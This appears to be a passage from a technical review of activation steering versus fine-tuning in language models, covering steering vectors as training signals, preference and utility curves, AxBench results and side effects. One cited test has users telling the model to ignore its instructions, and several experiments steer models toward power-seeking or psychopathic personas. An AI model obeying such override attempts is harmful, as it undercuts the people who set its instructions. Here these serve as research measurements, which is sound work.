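Training an activation to point in a chosen direction has a different effect from adding a vector to it. Suppose the honesty direction is (1, 0) and the current activation is (2, 2). Steering with a strength of 3 gives (5, 2), which has a cosine of 0.93 with the honesty direction. A loss that rewards a higher cosine would be lower for (2, 0), which has a cosine of 1. But (2, 0) has the same honesty component as the original activation, and it has lost the second component, which later layers may use for something else.

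In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) wanted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to stop thinking once it could answer a mathematics problem. A steering vector shortened its reasoning, but training the model to raise the cosine similarity between its activations and that vector made the model worse. In the most extreme run, its reasoning became 43% longer and its accuracy fell to 57%.

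It worked better to train the early layers, with the later layers frozen, to reproduce the whole steered activation, (5, 2) in the example. After training on 24 problems, the model used about 24% less reasoning on five unseen sets of problems, at roughly the same accuracy and without the vector. Repeating the training with a random vector of the same size made the reasoning slightly longer.

The runs that disturbed other directions most also tended to do the most damage. This doesn't prove that the disturbance caused the damage, because penalizing the disturbance stopped the model from learning the direction at all. Ackerman's loss also used the cosine and still gave good results, perhaps because honesty requires a smaller change or because its term for correct answers limited the harm.

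The trained model was better than the steered one in one respect. At a strength that shortened reasoning by 31%, steering lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%, because the vector pushed the model to stop whether or not it had an answer. The training target included the full push only once the model could already answer correctly. Training thus turned the fixed vector into a push whose strength depends on the problem, which a vector added at every token can't provide. The effect was fragile, though, and longer training in a single run weakened it.

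### Vectors as a training signal

What remains after the vector is gone depends on where it was during training. Let $h$ be the activation that the trained model produces on its own, $h_0$ the original activation, and $y$ the activation that would best fit the training text. Then, roughly,

$$\text{vector in the model being trained: } h \to y - \alpha v$$

$$\text{vector only in the target: } h \to h_0 + \alpha v$$

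In the first case, which includes preventative steering, the weights learn what the vector doesn't supply, while in the second they learn to reproduce the vector's effect.

Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, used a steering vector only to produce the training target. The vector was the difference between a model's activations on solutions that reached the right answer within a token limit and its activations on all its other attempts. A frozen copy of the model, steered with this vector, acted as the teacher. The student wrote its own solutions without steering and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

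After training, the student kept the benefit without the vector. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 67.6% to 71.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also had the highest average on each of the four other models tested, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point.

A related method targets sycophancy. In *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers each question several times, with a steering vector added at different positive and negative strengths. Reinforcement learning on these answers then updates the unsteered model. The reward combines correctness with a bonus proportional to the steering strength.

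One test gave Qwen3 4B questions in which the user pressed for a wrong answer. The original model was correct 23.6% of the time. After training with a steering vector, it was correct 64.2% of the time with the vector removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning did less well because the original model agreed with the user so often that many groups of answers contained no correct one to reward, whereas steering produced some correct answers.

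Part of the 40-point gain comes from training on correct answers, which would help even without the vector. The user was also always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to disregard every suggestion would do just as well as one that used independent judgment. Adding questions on which the user is right would distinguish the two.

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, instead added the vector to the model being trained. For each training question, they subtracted the model's average activation on its own answer from its average activation on the reference answer, then steered along this difference while training on the reference answer. Tested without any vector, Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 62.8% on GSM8K over three runs, compared with 58.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training with random vectors lowered accuracy, so the gain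 depended on the vector's direction.

The model kept its gain without the vector, but its weights hadn't learned the vector. Training had shifted the model's activations nearly at right angles to it (a cosine of about −0.05), whereas ordinary fine-tuning had shifted them partly along it. Adding the vector back at inference made the model less accurate. Chen, Vyas and colleagues think the vector supplied the style and format of the reference answers during training, leaving the weights to learn what made those answers correct. Preventative steering is supposed to work in a similar way, except that the vector supplies an unwanted trait instead of a style.

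Training on internal signals can also leave most of the benefit outside the weights. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own hallucinations, with rewards from probes on its activations. The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but it needs the probes at run time to flag doubtful claims and choose among possible corrections. Without the probes, the new weights would provide only 10 of those 58 percentage points, about a sixth of the reduction.

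## What is lost as a change is made stronger

An engineer can usually scale a change up or down after making it. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues changed one layer, multiplied the change by a strength $m$, and recorded what happened as $m$ moved away from zero in either direction. At $m = 0$ the model is unchanged, at $m = 1$ it has the change as first made, and at $m = -1$ the opposite change.

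They compared three forms of change: an update to a whole down-projection matrix, a LoRA on the same matrix, and a vector added to the residual stream. All three acted at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B or layer 14 of Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were to answer questions as a psychopathic person would, to give power-seeking answers, and to work one of ten AxBench concepts into a reply. They trained all three forms on the same examples by gradient descent, and also included a difference-in-means vector.

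### Preference and utility

Each test question comes with a pair of answers, one that shows the wanted behavior and one that shows its opposite. For a request to review a restaurant, one answer might praise the food and the other criticize it. Let $P_+$ be the probability that the model gives the wanted answer and $P_-$ the probability that it gives the other. Xu and colleagues define

$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

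Preference is the log-odds of the wanted answer against the unwanted one. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer instead of something else, such as gibberish or a Python script. The table uses invented probabilities for the restaurant review, where praise is the wanted behavior.

| Change | $P_+$ | $P_-$ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.41 |
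| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Strong | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

After the strong change, the model favors praise over criticism by nine to one, but 90% of the time it writes neither review.

Any two probabilities can be rewritten as a total and a ratio, but treating the total as a measure of competence is an assumption. The formula counts only two exact answers, so a steered model that writes a fluent review in different words also loses utility by this definition. When the answers differ in length, the method also allows replacing each answer's probability with an average per token. Two such averages can add up to more than 1, which makes the formula undefined.

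### The same shape for weights and activations

The curves for all three forms were similar. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as strength increased in either direction, and eventually leveled off.

The straight part has an explanation from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as weighing a concept $c$, such as a psychopathic persona, against its absence $c'$. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $x$,

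$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

On this account, examples in the prompt add to the last term as evidence, while steering adds to the term before it in proportion to the steering strength, so the two effects sum. A steady rise in log-odds can still look like a sudden switch, because going from −4 to 0 raises the probability from 2% to 50%, and going on to 2 raises it to 88%. With five personas and up to 128 examples in the prompt, the account's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's actual behavior.

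A straight line can't explain why preference flattens or why utility falls, so Xu and colleagues needed something more.

### What is assumed and what is fitted

Their explanation is that ordinary text keeps a model's activations in or near a limited region, which they call the activation manifold. A strong change pushes activations out of that region. Later layers were not trained on such activations and process them unreliably.

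They represent this with a validity factor $D(m)$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the change grows:

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u D_u(m) + b_u$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far the change points along the direction that determines preference. Utility has no such term because the researchers assume that the change is at right angles to whatever determines utility. For positive strengths, they chose

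$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

with separate values of $m_+$, $L$ and $p$ for negative strengths.

Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $L = 4$, $p = 1$ and the other constants are zero. Preference is then 1.6 at strength 1, 2.0 at strength 2 and 1.6 at strength 4, so increasing the strength eventually weakens the effect. With $p = 0.5$, preference would level off at 4, and with a smaller $p$ it would keep rising.

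The formula has nine adjustable numbers for each preference curve and can fit many smooth curves, so it isn't very surprising that most fits explained more than 95% of the variation. The fits confirm the shape of the curves but don't test the explanation, because the researchers didn't measure how far the activations had moved from the usual region. They assumed that the region exists and that leaving it causes the damage.

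Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. The model rescales the stream to a roughly standard length before each later layer processes it (one of the steps left out of the equations at the start). With the activation (2, 2) and the formality vector (3, −1) from the earlier example, steering at strength 10 gives (32, −8), and steering at strength 100 gives (302, −98). Scaled to length one, these are (0.97, −0.24) and (0.95, −0.31), nearly the same. Once the added vector dominates the stream, making it longer barely changes the rescaled stream, so both curves would flatten even if there were no manifold.

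This doesn't explain why utility falls at all, and the manifold account might still be right about that. One could test that account by comparing two changes of equal length, only one of which keeps activations close to those from ordinary text.

### Similar curves, different changes

The similarity between weight changes and vectors follows partly from the design of the experiment. The researchers confined each weight change to one matrix and measured probabilities on fixed answers, so the input $z$ to that matrix was the same at every strength. Scaling the update by $m$ therefore adds exactly $m\,\Delta W z$ to the matrix's output. In Qwen, that output goes straight into the residual stream, so for any one token the update acts as a steering vector of growing length. Gemma 2 first rescales the output to a roughly standard length, so the resulting change to the stream shifts direction as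 the strength grows and eventually levels off. Both methods will probably do damage if they move activations far enough, but a random vector probably would too. Similar curves are therefore evidence that large changes do damage in general, not that the two methods produce identical internal states.

Scaling a finished LoRA also differs from training it for longer. In the earlier example with a single number, the value that fit the training text was 3, and gradient descent stopped changing the weights once they produced it. Further training would leave the value at 3, but doubling the finished update gives 6, which fits the text as badly as no training. The curves therefore can't be used to determine what a model loses during a longer training run.

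The methods did differ in one of the researchers' own tests, which used curves fitted on the training questions to predict preference on the test questions. On the AxBench concepts, $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.65 to 0.80 for vectors, −0.56 to 0.74 for LoRA and −12.03 to −1.16 for updates to the whole matrix. A negative value means the curve predicted worse than the average would have. On the other two tasks, most curves for each method predicted preference well on the test questions.

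Xu and colleagues suggest that weight changes are more sensitive to new text because their effect varies with the input. Overfitting could also explain this sensitivity, since a whole matrix has millions of entries and each concept had only 64 training examples.

They also scored written answers on the AxBench concepts from 0 to 2. All the trained changes in this table used the ordinary fine-tuning objective.

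| Model | Unchanged | Whole matrix | LoRA | Trained vector | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

Each score covers only 80 test questions, but every trained change did better than the extracted vector. Neither changes to weights nor changes to activations did consistently better than the other. Gröger and colleagues had found much the same with trained vectors at every layer.

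### Prompting on AxBench

In the original AxBench comparison, prompting did better than any change to weights or activations. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt asking for each concept, and these prompts scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.615 for LoRA. Most of the difference came from the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, where prompting scored about 1.07 and LoRA about 0.59.

Difference-in-means vectors were among the best methods at detecting a concept in a text, ranking a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. A trained steering vector did so 91% of the time but was the worst of all the methods at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at making the model produce it.

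With every steering method, increasing the strength made answers less relevant to the instruction. This supports the utility curves with a better measure, because the judge rated the text the model wrote, while the curves used the probabilities of two prepared answers.

Later work changed the rankings. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors and LoRAs on the same concepts, with the same objectives and a similar search for good settings. The table shows scores with the ordinary fine-tuning objective.

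| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| LoRA | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Trained vector | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |

LoRA beat the vector on the smallest model and lost to it on the other three. The researchers caution that a more exhaustive search might have helped LoRA. At the least, the original ranking of fine-tuning above steering doesn't hold for every model and training recipe.

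Prompting is also vulnerable to users who argue against the instructions, which these scores don't capture. In another test, the model had to avoid 20 behaviors while the user told it to ignore its instructions. On the 27B model, a vector trained with the ordinary objective scored 0.700 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for a prompt placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it.

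Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does to activations. It moved them a long way at some tokens and barely at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They therefore trained vectors whose strength depends on the activation $h$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,v$$

Using one such vector at every layer, trained to reproduce the activations of a prompted model, raised AxBench scores to 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, higher than prompting on both. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Varying the strength accounted for only part of the improvement, since constant vectors trained in the same way scored 0.783 and 1.053.

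Heyman and Vandeputte also directly compared activations under steering and prompting, using sycophancy in a small Llama model. At the layer where they added a constant vector, steering moved the activations away from the prompted ones. In later layers, the steered activations came closer to the prompted ones, so these layers can apparently correct part of the error the vector introduced.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes AxBench because its concepts, which come from the features of sparse autoencoders, are often very fine-grained, and its test prompts are a random sample not designed to test those concepts. Working a narrow topic into an unrelated answer is also an odd task, and good performance on it may not carry over to traits like honesty.

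Steering with autoencoder features had done badly on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labeled these features more carefully, which brought the features' scores close to the LoRA reference but still below prompting. Their simpler labels also raised the prompting scores. They still call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in production.

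### Side effects at matched tasks

AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, and ran 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. That average weights eleven measures equally, so a developer who cares mostly about one of them might reach a different conclusion.

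The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 2B, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All the numbers are changes on a scale from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
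| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

In English, LoRA and difference-in-means steering reduced relevance by about the same amount, but LoRA added more than three times as much of the concept and reduced fluency far less. When the prompts changed language, the concept gain from difference-in-means steering stayed at about 0.31, while its side effects more than doubled. A developer who checked only whether the concept still appeared would miss the increase in side effects.

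Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, so the cause was probably an overlap between concepts rather than a general benefit of small disturbances. The hallucination vector's effect on refusal may be a similar case. Xu and colleagues also saw utility rise slightly at small strengths, and suggested that the original model may not lie exactly on the manifold. Overlap could also explain this rise, but that would contradict their assumption that the change is at right angles to utility.

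### Steering a fine-tuned model against social bias

Fine-tuning a model can change how a steering vector affects it. In 2025, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

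An overall bias score can hide this difference. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 50 with a stereotype, 30 with its opposite and 20 with something unrelated. Steering then turns 15 of the unrelated completions into opposites of the stereotype, so the counts become 50, 45 and 5. Stereotypes fall from 62.5% to 52.6% of the relevant completions, and the model looks less biased even though it produces as many stereotypes as before.

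The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they spread less evenly over the available directions. Different behaviors would then overlap more, so a vector aimed at one would disturb others. Testing this hypothesis would require measuring anisotropy at several points during fine-tuning, applying the same vector at each, and checking whether its effects on other behaviors change with anisotropy.

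### Inputs on which steering fails

An average can also hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. If steering raises preference by 3 on 80% of questions and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average still rises by 2.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the training activations to find out why steering is unreliable. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat to build difference-in-means vectors for 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each pair of contrasting examples, Braun measured the cosine between its difference in activations and the average difference. Steering was more reliable when these cosines were higher and when examples with and without the behavior were better separated along the steering direction.

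Suppose the two examples differ by (3, 1) in half the pairs and by (−3, 1) in the other half. The average difference is (0, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either one. Steering with this average doesn't change the first number, even though the examples in each pair differ mostly in that number. A LoRA could learn to raise it on some inputs and lower it on others.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. But the evidence is correlational, and Braun tested only one steering method. Some behaviors may be hard to install by any method, perhaps because the model barely represents them. Training a LoRA on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If the LoRA succeeded on the inputs where the vector failed, the problem would be using one fixed direction.

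Heyman and Vandeputte provide some evidence that using the same strength at every token is part of the problem. They trained vectors to make models follow formatting instructions that weren't in the prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, a constant vector at one layer reached 10.7% accuracy, compared with 10.6% without steering, while a vector whose strength varied by token reached 54.9%. They set the overall strength to 1 for both, so the constant vector might have done better with tuning. Constant vectors at every layer reached 36.9% on Gemma 2 2B, and on Mistral 7B they beat the varying ones, 69.2% to 61.1%.
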